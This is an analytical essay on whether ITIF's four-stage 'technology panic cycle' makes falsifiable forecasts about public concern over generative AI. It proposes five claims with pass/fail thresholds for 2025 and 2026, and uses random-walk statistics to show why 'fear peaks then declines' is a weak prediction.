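# Does the technology panic cycle make testable predictions about concern over AI?

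## The four-stage panic cycle and where its authors placed AI

The technology panic cycle is a four-stage model of how public fear of a new technology changes over time. At first hardly anyone worries about it. Then fear climbs, peaks, and fades as people get used to the technology. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn developed the model in 2015 to describe fears about privacy. In May 2023 Castro and Patrick Grady applied it to generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published both reports.

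The idea that fear of a new technology always fades is appealing because people once feared novels and portable cameras, and hardly anyone does now. Whether it makes testable predictions about fear of AI depends on exactly what its authors claimed and when. By December 2026, their placement of AI on the curve is more than three and a half years old, which is long enough to compare it with events.

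### A hype cycle for fear

ITIF published Castro and McQuinn's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* in September 2015. Castro and McQuinn offered the cycle as a corollary to the "hype cycle", a model from the research and advisory firm Gartner of how expectations for a new technology change. Tim Henwood (2015) compared the two in *Panic in Privacy City*, a post on the blog of New Zealand's privacy regulator. In Gartner's model, expectations rise to a peak, fall into a trough of disillusionment and then recover to a plateau. In Castro and McQuinn's, fear rises to a single peak, then falls and stays down apart from some brief relapses.

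They blamed the rise in panic on privacy advocates for making exaggerated claims that reach the public and policymakers through the news media. They also thought the panic did harm, and noted that seven in ten consumers said privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass, a computer worn like glasses, which Google had by then discontinued.

Their evidence came mostly from the histories of photography, the transistor, and RFID tags, the small radio chips that identify goods. For RFID, Castro's slides for the launch, *The Sky is Not Falling* (2015), showed the number of articles on RFID and privacy in each two-year period from 2000 to 2015. He and McQuinn also placed technologies on the curve that had not yet completed the cycle. Henwood reported that they put behavioural advertising and facial recognition near the top, with drones, wearable devices and the internet of things still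 climbing.

Adam Thierer, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who spoke at the launch, liked the report. His *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (Technology Liberation Front, 2015) placed it in a line of work on "moral panics", the sociologists' name for public alarm out of proportion to its object. His one substantial complaint was that Castro and McQuinn never said how serious a privacy harm would have to be before panic made sense. This omission matters because concern can rise and fall in the same way whether people outgrow a foolish fear or act on a sensible one.

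### From privacy to generative AI

The second report, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), appeared on 1 May 2023 from the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF policy center that Castro directs. It kept the curve and the names of the stages. The 2015 version covered fears for privacy, while the new one covered fears of every kind, from lost jobs and corrupted youth to the end of humanity. It also added case studies of printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures, which Grady and Castro chose because each, like generative AI, made new kinds of content much cheaper to produce and spread. They called the trajectory "predictable" and therefore advised governments to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until the last stage.

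This advice comes from ITIF, a nonprofit that Robert Atkinson founded in 2006 and that calls itself nonpartisan. One of its stated first principles is that innovation is "almost always a force for good". Corporations, charitable foundations and individuals fund it, and the Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* page lists the same three kinds of supporter. In July 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* page listed donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They included Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which sell AI or the chips it runs on. The list covers only one recent year, so it doesn't show who donated in 2015 or 2023.

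Money from AI companies is a good reason to check the model carefully, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong. Grady and Castro make a similar argument against the other side. They write that alarm is a lucrative business, and they point to the nearly $15 million that the funder Open Philanthropy gave between 2016 and 2020 to a nonprofit set up by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. We can't tell from either side's funding whether fear of AI rose or fell after 2023.

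### The stages and the turning points

Three turning points separate the four stages, and different people drive each stage. Grady and Castro's history of recorded sound can illustrate all four.

The first stage is Trusting Beginnings. Inventors, engineers and a few commentators know about the technology, but almost nobody uses it, and fear is low because the public has little to be afraid of. Edison invented his phonograph in 1877, and for years the recordings were too poor to threaten live musicians. The stage ends at the *point of panic*, when campaigners raise the alarm. These campaigners are privacy advocates in the 2015 version and a looser category of "alarmists" and "doomsayers" in the 2023 version. According to Grady and Castro, the alarm catches on because the public and the press know too little about the technology to doubt it. For recorded sound, they place the point of panic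 around the time some artists began to live entirely off records, and they cite an essay from the early 1900s in which the composer John Philip Sousa warned that recordings would degrade the skill of music.

The next stage is Rising Panic, in which the campaigners gain allies. Industries that stand to lose often take the lead. Journalists join in because frightening stories attract readers, and lawmakers make the fears somewhat more respectable by repeating them in hearings, speeches and draft bills. Each outlet tries to outdo the last, so the claims get wilder until only the most outrageous ones get attention. This point, at the top of the curve, is the *height of hysteria*. In the example, American newspapers of the 1920s blamed jazz for suicides and murder, and in 1930 the musicians' union unsuccessfully asked the federal radio regulator to limit the playing of records on air.

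In the third stage, Deflating Fears, fear declines as ordinary users try the tool, like it, and notice that the disasters haven't happened. Campaigners continue but get less of a response. A scandal or a new feature can still set off what Grady and Castro call a "micropanic", a brief return of fear. By 1942, for example, recordings filled 55.9% of the music time on 796 American radio stations. When the union banned its members from recording that year, a poll found that 73% of Americans wanted legal action against the union. The stage ends at the *point of practicality*, by which time society has absorbed the technology and people have stopped believing the warnings.

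The next stage is Moving On, when the old fears look silly, calmer people run policy, and the campaigners have found something newer to worry about. ITIF has given two thresholds for this stage, so a poll could place a technology in it under one but not the other. ITIF's press release for the first report, *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015), required "the vast majority of consumers" to have stopped believing the advocates' claims. Its account of the launch event, *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?*, required only a majority of the public to have lost its fear.

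### Why fear is supposed to fall

The proposed cause of the decline is experience. In this account, as more people use the technology, they come to understand it and, as Castro put it in the press release, "discover that the supposed privacy nightmare has not come to pass". They see that campaigners exaggerated, so they worry less, and the media lose interest too because their audience is less excitable.

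Grady and Castro also use popularity to explain why fear *rises*. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, reached 100 million users in two months, and they write that the fervor around generative AI was a function of how popular and available it had become. So wider use increases fear in the second stage and reduces it in the third. These could both be true if the first wave of use mostly produces headlines and only long familiarity produces calm. But then we can't tell from the number of users alone which side of the peak we are on.

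Grady and Castro's own account also includes causes of declining fear other than experience. They grant that the absence of a disaster doesn't mean there was never a risk, since society and markets often adapted to reduce it. Castro and McQuinn had made a similar point in 2015 about social norms, which discourage many feasible uses of a technology. The musicians' union, for example, gave up its recording ban in return for royalties, and Grady and Castro date the fall in fear to after this bargain. Familiarity may have helped, but the royalties surely did too. Henwood went further and argued that privacy scares make later products safer, because businesses learn from them where the danger lies. The remark that new panics crowd out old ones suggests that fear can also fade because attention moves elsewhere, even if nobody feels safer.

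### Generative AI in May 2023

Grady and Castro date the start of generative AI's panic cycle to 2014, when the researcher Ian Goodfellow proposed making images by training two neural networks against each other. They place the following years in the Trusting Beginnings stage. Deepfakes, which are convincing fake pictures or videos of real people, bothered some observers from 2017 on, but fears generally stayed low, and Grady and Castro found hopeful press articles as late as 2020.

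The first alarm, in their account, came in 2022. An artist won a prize at a state fair with a picture made by AI, and other artists organised protests against such tools. A Google employee said the company's chatbot had become sentient. ChatGPT's release then brought headlines calling the college essay dead and chatbots psycho. By the spring of 2023 lawmakers had joined in, which happens in the second stage of the cycle. Members of the European Parliament were drafting amendments to treat text generators as "high risk", and Italy's data protection authority had banned ChatGPT.

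Grady and Castro concluded that the panic appeared to be "at the Rising Panic stage, not yet at the height of hysteria". The figure in the web version of their report places it at the same point. ITIF's press release of the same day, *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”*, described the peak as near. This placement implies a forecast that fear of generative AI would rise further after 1 May 2023, peak, and then fall. Grady and Castro gave no date for the peak or the fall.

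They were also vague about which fear they meant. The report is about generative AI, and much of it discusses art, jobs and misinformation. But to show that the panic was heading for its peak, they cite the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 25,000 people, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in AI development. They also cite Yudkowsky's reply that the letter didn't go far enough and that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. Both express AI safety concern (concern that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe), which is different from disliking AI art.

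A calm start in 2014 is plausible for fear of image generators but looks wrong for AI safety concern. Grady and Castro's own first reference is a paper that Atkinson published through ITIF in June 2016, "'It's Going to Kill Us!' and Other Myths about the Future of Artificial Intelligence". Atkinson evidently thought, six years before the point of panic, that this fear was already prominent enough to need an answer. A fair test therefore has to follow AI safety concern separately from the rest, because the two could peak at different times, or only one of them could fade.

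### Forecasts that could fail

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The idea is best known from the philosopher Karl Popper's lecture *Science* (1957), which describes how he reached it by comparing Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, so it would have been refuted if astronomers had looked and found no shift. Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. On his theory, a man who drowns a child needed to prove that he dared commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save one needed to prove that he dared attempt a rescue. Adler's admirers thought it a strength that the theory fitted every case, but Popper thought it a weakness, because a theory that fits whatever people do can't be used to predict what they will do next. He also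 wanted the conditions of failure agreed in advance, though he conceded that in practice one contrary observation is never enough, because measurements can be wrong too (both points are in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry). Nothing observed by 2026 could contradict the claim that fear of AI will fade eventually, so a test of the panic cycle by that date needs a more specific prediction, such as that fewer Americans will say they are worried about AI in 2026 than in 2023.

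It also matters whether a claim was made before the facts were known, which philosophers call prediction, or fitted to them afterward, which they call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and guesses that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory on the same evidence, but almost anyone would rather bet with the second person, who seems to have some method. According to Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), it is widely believed that evidence supports a theory less if it was known beforehand. Serious opponents of this view include John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue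 of prediction "altogether imaginary" and held that what counts is whether there were independent grounds for the hypothesis to begin with. The dispute matters less for the panic cycle because the historical fit is so loose. Grady and Castro chose three technologies that they already knew the public had accepted, then decided in retrospect where each turning point fell. With that much freedom, one could fit the curve to almost any fear that rose and later fell.

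ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016) applies the cycle to both future and past changes in concern. It discusses a Pew Research Center survey, published in January 2016, on when Americans would trade personal information for some benefit. ITIF forecast that if Pew repeated the survey in a few years, worry about newer technologies, such as smart thermostats and insurers' monitoring devices in cars, would have declined. That forecast could prove wrong. ITIF also compared Pew's results with a 2004 survey in which 52% of Americans worried about how much information supermarkets collected. In Pew's survey, only 32% found a loyalty card that tracks purchases an unacceptable trade, and ITIF called this a change "predicted by the Privacy Panic Cycle". But the two surveys asked different questions, and Castro and McQuinn had published the cycle only four months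 before Pew's results came out, when nearly all of the twelve years between the surveys had passed. The 2023 placement of generative AI in the cycle is a forecast, like the one about thermostats, because Grady and Castro published it while fear was, by their own reckoning, still rising.

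## Turning the cycle into claims that could prove false

Grady and Castro's forecast for generative AI gave no date or size, so nobody could have said in May 2023 what would count against it. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) described the same habit among pundits, who leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. He thought this was quite rational, since the world is full of surprises and pundits want to keep their followers. Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem by making people give explicit probabilities that well-defined outcomes will happen by set dates.

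Vague words leave a lot of room for interpretation. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people what probabilities such phrases conveyed, and according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, most put "a real possibility" somewhere between about 20% and about 80%. According to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, American intelligence agencies had the same problem and have since replaced vague words with numbers. The panic cycle's vaguest words are about how fast fears fade. In a passage that Thierer quoted on the Technology Liberation Front, Castro and McQuinn wrote that fears "eventually decline over time". But ITIF's invitation to Castro's launch event that same month described privacy concerns that "rapidly dissipate". A decline that takes thirty years fits "eventually" but clearly not "rapidly".

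### What to settle before looking at the data

Anyone testing the cycle has to specify, in this order, what people fear, which people fear it, how to measure their fear, by when it should have fallen, and what result would count as failure. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* passes on similar advice for writers of forecasting questions, who should define their terms and leave little room for dispute over who was right.

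The object of fear comes first. AI safety concern needs a score of its own, apart from worry about jobs, art and misinformation.

American adults are the natural population to survey, since ITIF's survey examples are mostly American. Campaigners and researchers would be the wrong people to ask. Under the model, "alarmists" keep issuing warnings long after everyone else has calmed down, so their persistence doesn't count against it.

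Concern has to be measured the same way each time. ITIF's 2016 article compared two surveys that didn't do this. In Pew's survey that year, 54% of Americans accepted workplace cameras as a guard against theft and 24% didn't. In a 2005 study, 15% had agreed with such cameras and 43% had disagreed. ITIF took this as a decline in concern, though it conceded that the methods differed. But 42% of people gave neither answer in 2005, against 22% in Pew's survey. The earlier questionnaire may have offered a more inviting middle option, which would explain some of the change.

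The two reading dates, February 2025 and December 2026, fall 21 and 43 months after Grady and Castro published. Their historical cycles took far longer, so a failed prediction at the early date counts only against a version of the model with a faster cycle. The peak needs a fixed window, or a defender of the model could move it to whenever fear turned out to be highest. In its press release of 1 May 2023, ITIF said the height of hysteria was near. "Near" could generously mean within twelve months, so the *main peak* here means the highest reading between 1 May 2023 and 30 April 2024.

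The last step is to specify what result would count as failure. Ideally, Grady and Castro would have done this in 2023. Anyone who does it in December 2026 already knows roughly how concern over AI has developed, and could unknowingly choose thresholds that favour the answer they prefer. Using round numbers and explaining the choices openly reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

### Worry, attention, salience and policy activity

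"Fear" in the panic cycle could refer to at least four measurable things. Worry is how many people tell pollsters that AI concerns them, and how strongly. Attention is how much the press writes about AI and how often people search for it. Salience is how highly people rank AI among public problems. Policy activity is what governments do about AI.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that attention to a threat can fall without people worrying about it less. A team including Valentina Bosetti and Elke Weber used the pandemic as a natural experiment in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023). They tracked what people said they worried about, what they said they paid attention to, and how much Twitter and the news discussed each threat. As COVID-19 took over, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. Someone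 who had only the news counts would have concluded that people were becoming less worried about both.

Not all the evidence agrees. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* analysed the wording of nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022 and found that expressions of fear and anxiety declined. But people who tweet about the climate are a small, self-selected part of the public, and they can change their tone without feeling any calmer. I would trust a repeated survey question over either kind of count to show what the public feels.

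People's behavior can show a different trend. *Shifts in Privacy Concerns* used three million observations from 2001 to 2008 of whether people answering an online survey would reveal their income. Refusals rose over those years, which overlap with the period in which ITIF thought concern about loyalty cards was falling. Both could be true, since income and grocery purchases are different kinds of information. One possible explanation for the rise in refusals is that people had gained experience with information technology and become more aware of its privacy problems. The panic cycle instead holds that experience reduces concern.

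ITIF has itself used different measures. Castro's 2015 chart for RFID tags counted articles, so it measured attention, while the Google Glass figure measured worry. The Glass figure matches a poll by the market research firm Toluna. The Benton Institute's *74% of Americans Won't Wear Google Glass Because of Privacy Worries* reports that 72% of Americans in that poll said concerns such as privacy would keep them from wearing the device (the headline and the text differ by two points). Glass wasn't yet on open sale, so hardly any of them had tried it. In Toluna's Australian survey, reported in B&T's *Google Glass* (2014), 71% had privacy concerns about Glass and 41% would still consider buying it. Those figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% of respondents had privacy concerns and would still consider buying Glass. Rising sales therefore don't prove that worry has fallen.

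In the 2023 report, Grady and Castro use newspaper stories from 1863 to 1897, again a measure of attention, to mark the height of hysteria over novels. For films, they mostly use policy activity, such as the British film censors' expansion of their rules from two in 1913 to seven by 1926.

Two of Castro's 2015 slides are titled "Poll Numbers Should Not Drive Policymaking". One quotes a Federal Trade Commission staff report, which cited a survey in which 87% of consumers were concerned about the data that smart devices collect. ITIF can use polls to track fear and advise lawmakers to ignore them without contradiction, because a poll can measure fear accurately and still be a poor guide to harm. But ITIF treated falling poll numbers in 2016 as evidence for the cycle, so it can't dismiss a poll that shows fear of AI staying high.

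Salience can fall even when fear doesn't, because someone as frightened of AI as ever may still name prices as the country's biggest problem. Policy activity can continue after concern fades, because laws can outlast the mood that produced them. This is one reason the political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood looked at government activity as well as public attention when they tested a similar staged model in 1985. Using more measures also makes it easier to find one that fell. If four independent measures each had an even chance of falling, at least one would fall 15 times in 16. Each claim therefore needs its own measure, chosen in advance.

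### Five claims from the 2023 text

Claim 1 is that worry and attention peak, then fall and stay down. It includes attention because Grady and Castro also expect the media to "slowly lose attention". Worry and attention get separate scores because one can fall without the other.

Claim 2 is that fear falls because use spreads. The best evidence for this would be repeated surveys of the same people showing that worry fell more among those who started using AI than among those who didn't. Finding that users are calmer than non-users isn't enough, since calm people may be the ones who take up AI.

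Claim 3 is that later flare-ups stay smaller than the main peak. Grady and Castro write that the public is "less easily fooled" by the time of these micropanics, but they never measure one. Their history includes the British scare over violent home videos in the 1980s, during which Parliament made it illegal to supply videos that the film censors had not approved. They give no figures to show whether this scare was smaller than the one over cinema sixty years earlier. News coverage is the best measure here, since most polls are too infrequent to catch a brief surge.

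Claim 4, that lawmakers' interest subsides with the fear, takes more interpretation. Its only direct support is the statement that "cooler heads lead policy conversations" in the last stage. But the advice to postpone laws until that stage makes little sense unless lawmakers have calmed down by then. The claim fails if lawmakers stay interested after the fear subsides, or if they lose interest while the public is still afraid. ITIF might welcome the second outcome, but the cycle would not explain it. The count should include new restrictions on AI but exclude subsidies and repeals, which are hardly signs of fear.

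Claim 5 is that most of the feared harms don't arrive. Grady and Castro write "many", which could be true even if just as many did arrive, so "most" is stricter. The harms to count are those in their opening paragraph: job destruction, declining human intelligence, loss of privacy, algorithmic manipulation and the end of humanity. A harm has arrived if official statistics show, or a court or public inquiry finds, that AI has caused damage on the scale the warnings described. This is still the loosest of the five tests, partly because the warnings were vague. For example, Grady and Castro quote Yuval Noah Harari and Tristan Harris as writing that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans", which no outcome could prove false because of the word "might".

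The first four claims are about how people and governments behave, and only claim 5 is about the danger itself.

### The marks

The pass marks in the table are new. Grady and Castro set none of their own and never agreed to these. "Points" are percentage points on a repeated survey question. A result between a pass and a fail leaves the claim open.

| Claim | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
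| 1a. Worry falls and stays down | Pass: at least 5 points below the main peak. Fail: at or above it. | Pass: at least 10 points below the main peak in two readings running. Fail: less than 5 points below it. |
| 1b. Attention falls and stays down | Pass: three-month average at least a quarter below the main peak. Fail: at or above it. | Pass: at least half below the main peak for a full year. Fail: less than a quarter below it. |
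| 2. Fear falls because use spreads | Pass: use up by 10 points or more and worry down by 5 or more. Fail: use up by 10 or more and worry at or above the main peak. | Pass: as in 2025, and worry fell more among new users than among non-users. Fail: use up by 10 or more and worry down by less than 5, or new users' worry fell no more than non-users'. |
| 3. Flare-ups stay smaller | Pass: no month of coverage after April 2024 above three-quarters of the main peak's highest month. Fail: one matches or beats it. | The same marks. |
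| 4. Lawmakers' interest subsides with the fear | Pass: fewer new restrictions than the year before, and worry down by 5 points or more. Fail: more restrictions, or fewer while worry is at or above the main peak. | Pass: new restrictions at least a third below the busiest year, and worry down by 10 points or more. Fail: a record year for restrictions, or a third fewer while worry is down by less than 5. |
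| 5. Most feared harms don't arrive | Pass: at most two of the five have arrived. Fail: three or more. | The same marks. |

The 5-point threshold is based on sampling error. When two polls of 1,000 people each find that about half are worried, chance alone can easily produce a 4-point gap between them. Ten points is well above that, and requiring two readings in a row guards against one odd poll. The fractions for coverage and restrictions are rougher judgments, and someone else might reasonably choose a third where the table uses a quarter.

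The marks for February 2025 are lenient because the model doesn't specify how fast the cycle moves. The table also doesn't require AI to have reached the Moving On stage by December 2026, though ITIF's looser definition of that stage, that most people don't fear the technology, would be easy to check. Any pass on claim 5 is provisional because a harm that hasn't occurred by December 2026 may occur later.

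### Why "it peaks, then declines" is nearly empty

The predictions need points and fractions as well as the shape of the curve, because a series with no cycle in it will usually have peaked and declined too.

Suppose a pollster takes 12 readings of worry and they come out in random order, with no trend and no ties. The highest is equally likely to be in any of the 12 places, so the probability that it comes last is 1/12. The probability that it comes earlier is 11/12, or about 92%, and then somebody looking back can say that worry peaked and declined. Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, give the general rule that the last of *k* independent readings is the highest with probability 1/*k*, whatever distribution they come from.

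A random walk is a better model of real opinion, because each month's worry starts from the previous month's. The walk starts at zero and takes 12 steps, each decided by a coin toss, going up one for heads and down one for tails. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible paths, all equally likely. The paths that finish at their highest level can be counted by reading them backwards, which turns each into a path that never rises above its starting level. By symmetry, there are as many of these as there are paths that never fall below their starting level.

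Harvard's *Math 191 Notes* (2003) derive the count for a closely related set, the walks of 2*m* steps that never return to their starting level. There are as many of these walks as there are ways to get exactly *m* heads in 2*m* tosses, and the same number of walks never fall below the start. For 12 tosses, that number is 924. The walk therefore finishes below an earlier high with probability 1 − 924/4,096, or about 77%, even though only coin tosses drive it.

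The 77% chance that a walk ends below its earlier high applies only to coin-flip steps. In *Statistics of the Number of Records for Random Walks and Lévy Flights*, Mounaix, Majumdar and Schehr (2020) show that when a walk moves in whole units, the result depends on which jumps are allowed. If the steps can be any size and are as likely to go up as down, the formula that Godrèche and colleagues give for such walks puts the chance at about 84% after 12 steps, however large the steps tend to be. The chance also rises with more readings. For coin tosses, it goes from 77% after 12 to 89% after 48, which is about four years of monthly readings.

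The bare claim rules out a steady climb in which each reading is higher than the last, but little else. It rules out much more if it also states the size of the fall. Read backwards, a walk that finishes six or more steps below its maximum becomes one that at some point gets six or more steps from its start in a given direction. Only 378 of the 4,096 paths do this, about 9%. A forecast of a fall that large by a stated date therefore has a real chance of being wrong, and a forecast that worry will then stay down has a bigger one.

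### How much a correct forecast is worth

The usual way to weigh such a result is with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one theory divided by its probability under a rival. Multiplying the earlier odds of the first theory over its rival by this ratio gives the odds after the result.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a large fall in worry by December 2026 has an 80% chance if the panic cycle is right, and a 20% chance if a rival theory, that worry merely drifts, is right. Someone who starts out undecided gives the cycle odds of 1 to 1. If the large fall happens, those odds are multiplied by 80/20 and become 4 to 1, so the probability of the cycle rises from 50% to 80%. If it doesn't happen, the odds are multiplied by 20/80 and become 1 to 4, so the probability drops to 20%. A sceptic who began at 1 to 3 would end at 4 to 3 after a large fall,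 or about 57%.

A more cautious defender might give a large fall only a 50% chance. The undecided person's confidence in the cycle would then rise to about 71% instead of 80% if the fall happened, and drop to about 38% instead of 20% if it didn't.

Predicting only that worry will be below some earlier high is a much weaker test of the cycle. Even if the cycle made this outcome certain, the outcome also has a 77% chance under the coin-flip walk, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3.

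A defender could say that a large fall fits the cycle, that a plateau means the peak is lasting longer than usual, and that a new high means the peak is still to come. This version allows every path and gives no reason to expect one more than another, so its defender can only use the rival's estimates of 20% for a large fall and 80% for everything else. The ratio is then 1 whether or not a large fall occurs, and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

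## The clauses that let the cycle absorb a wrong forecast

Grady and Castro's text contains protective clauses, which let a defender of the panic cycle treat an unexpected outcome as consistent with the model. They concern how long the stages last, where the peak is, what a return of fear means, which technology people fear, and whether AI could be an exception.

### How long a cycle takes

If Americans are as worried about AI in December 2026 as they were in 2023, a defender of the model can say that the cycle is running slowly, and nothing in it rules this out. The table of stages in ITIF's press release of May 2023 describes each stage but gives no durations. Grady and Castro's case studies do include dates, but those dates allow for some very slow cycles.

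| Technology | Alarm | Peak | Calm | Alarm to calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed books | 1817: the poet Coleridge laments "the multitude of books" | 1863–1897: newspapers blame novels for suicides and runaway boys | 1952: a newspaper worries that British children can't read | 135 years |
| Recorded sound | 1908: Sousa's essay against "mechanical music" | 1920s: newspapers blame jazz for murder and suicide | Mid-1940s: the musicians' union gives up its recording ban | About 37 years |
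| Film | 1907: Denmark's justice minister warns police chiefs about cinemas | 1920s: censors tighten their rules | 1932: Britain's home secretary says cinema prevents more crime than it causes | 25 years |

These dates are approximate. Grady and Castro name no point of panic for film, so the table uses the earliest official warning they quote. They date the newspaper article about British children to 1952 in their text and 1953 in their endnote. Ending the cycle for books in about 1903, when newspapers had moved on to the dangers of reading in bed, would shorten it to 86 years. The cycle for recorded sound could also start in 1878, when The New York Times suggested using a hemp rope on Edison, which would lengthen it to about 67 years.

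The cases, taken as they stand, allow roughly 25 to 135 years between alarm and calm. Counting from the alarm of 2022, fear of generative AI would subside between 2047 and 2157. December 2026 is therefore far too early to judge the undated version of the model, but this also means that Grady and Castro made no near-term forecast with that version.

But the slow cases are a poor excuse for a late fall in concern over AI. For film and recorded sound, at least 13 years passed between the alarm and the start of the peak, and for books it was 46. At film's pace, the peak for generative AI would come in about 2035. Yet ITIF said in May 2023, less than a year after the first alarm, that the peak was near, so it must have thought this cycle was running many times faster than the one for film.

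One could estimate when calm would arrive by assuming that concern over AI rises and falls in the same proportions as in the historical cases, but at a different speed. If the alarm came in September 2022 and the peak by April 2024, the end of the window set for the main peak, the rise took 20 months. Measured from the start of each peak, the fall took about as long as the rise for film, 1.6 times as long for recorded sound and 1.9 times as long for books. Calm would then arrive between late 2025 and the middle of 2027. ITIF hasn't published any such calculation, and the historical dates are too rough to put much weight on this one, but it would have been a forecast that could fail.

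### Why nobody can see the peak coming

The cycle can also absorb a new high in worry, since that only means the peak hadn't arrived yet. Grady and Castro describe the height of hysteria as the time when only the most outrageous claims remain, which seems possible to recognise as it happens. But they call a Daily Star headline from January 2023, about evil robots driving humans extinct, "unbeatable", and still concluded in May that the height was yet to come.

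Hindsight doesn't always show when a panic began to fade, either. Grady and Castro list some British local authorities' ban on the gangster film *Scarface* in 1932 as a sign of hysteria over film. They also cite the home secretary's kind words about cinema that same year as evidence that the hysteria had begun to subside.

### Relapses, new cycles and new technologies

If fear falls and then comes back, a defender of the model can call a small return, after a scandal or a new feature, a micropanic, and a large one the start of another cycle. In the model, "new panics crowd out the old" and the process repeats. The idea that panic recurs goes back to the first version, ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), whose summary says that hysteria keeps recurring "because memories fade".

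Grady and Castro never say how big a micropanic can get before it counts as something else. They write that society had moved on from its fear of film by the time of the British scare over violent home videos, and they count that scare among the "subsequent micropanics", although it had a "height" of its own and led to a law. In music, they write that new inventions "reliably resurrect similar panics", and give disco as an example. Even the last stage doesn't require calm, because in the case of books "lingering fears persisted" after it had begun. Suppose that fear of AI surges in 2026 over agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A defender of the cycle could call the surge a micropanic if agents are a new feature of generative AI, or a new cycle if they are a new technology, and would not have to admit in either case that the old fear failed to fade.

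The choice of technology matters even without a surge, because fear can rise about one technology while staying flat about a closely related one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults that ended in July 2026. In four months, opposition to local data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, had risen 12 points to 61%. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years was 39%, statistically unchanged. A critic of the panic cycle could count data centers and say that fear is soaring, while a defender could leave them out and say that it has levelled off. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) argued in February 2026 that data center sceptics were worried about local impacts and not about AI. He may well be right, but anyone testing the cycle should decide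 whether data centers count before seeing the results.

### "This Time Is Not Different"

Grady and Castro title one of their lessons for policymakers "This Time Is Not Different", and write that alarmists often claim the technology they fear is unique. They have a good example in Tristan Harris, a former technologist who campaigns against social media and AI. He once said that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, but newspapers had claimed that bicycles drove people insane. Harris's mistake about the history of bicycles is little evidence about whether AI resembles them.

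Taken literally, this clause makes the model stricter, because if there are no exceptions, a single technology that people never stopped fearing would refute it. In practice the clause mostly protects the model, because Grady and Castro treat the claim that AI is different as one more symptom of panic. Unlike a novel, an AI agent can take actions of its own. This real difference might affect both how dangerous the technology is and how long people stay afraid of it, but a defender of the model can discount the difference as alarmism without examining it.

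### Where people have placed AI since 2017

People placed AI on the curve long before the 2023 report. Ryan Hagemann did so in *The Creeping Hysteria Over Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and dated 17 April 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. He cited Castro and McQuinn's cycle and credited Thierer with the judgment that AI was in the "rising panic" stage. His evidence was a poll of 2,200 American adults, in which 73% of Democrats, 74% of Republicans and 65% of independents wanted national regulations on AI. Wanting regulation isn't quite the same as being afraid, and Hagemann admitted that it would be interesting to know what was driving people's concerns. He wrote that the peak had not yet come, that it would probably come sooner than many expected, and that the frenzy would "inevitably pass".

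Three months later, Hagemann thought the peak had come. Elon Musk had just told America's state governors that AI threatened humanity's existence and needed strict regulation. In *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, dated 21 July 2017, Hagemann answered that the height of the hysteria meant "we're probably on the cusp of a period of deflating dread".

This account is hard to reconcile with the 2023 report. Grady and Castro put 2017 in the Trusting Beginnings stage, when fears were generally low, and wrote in May 2023 that fears about AI had "reached new levels". A defender of the cycle could say that Hagemann meant AI in general, including self-driving cars, while Grady and Castro meant generative AI. Or the panic of 2017 may have faded, as Hagemann expected, before another cycle began. Either could be true. But a reader who took comfort from Hagemann's forecast would surely have wanted to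 know that fear might be higher than ever within six years.

The next person to announce a peak was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic". In May 2024, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) called 2023 and the first months of 2024 "banner years" for panics about AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. By 30 December, Weiss-Blatt had written in Techdirt's *2024* (2024) that the panic had "reached a peak and then fell down" and had reached the point of practicality, when people no longer believe the doomsayers. Her evidence was mostly about policy. The lead author of the EU's AI Act had said the law might have set the bar too high, California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill, and the incoming Trump administration seemed less inclined to listen to warnings. One of the first readers to comment disagreed, saying that the panic was,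 if anything, higher than before.

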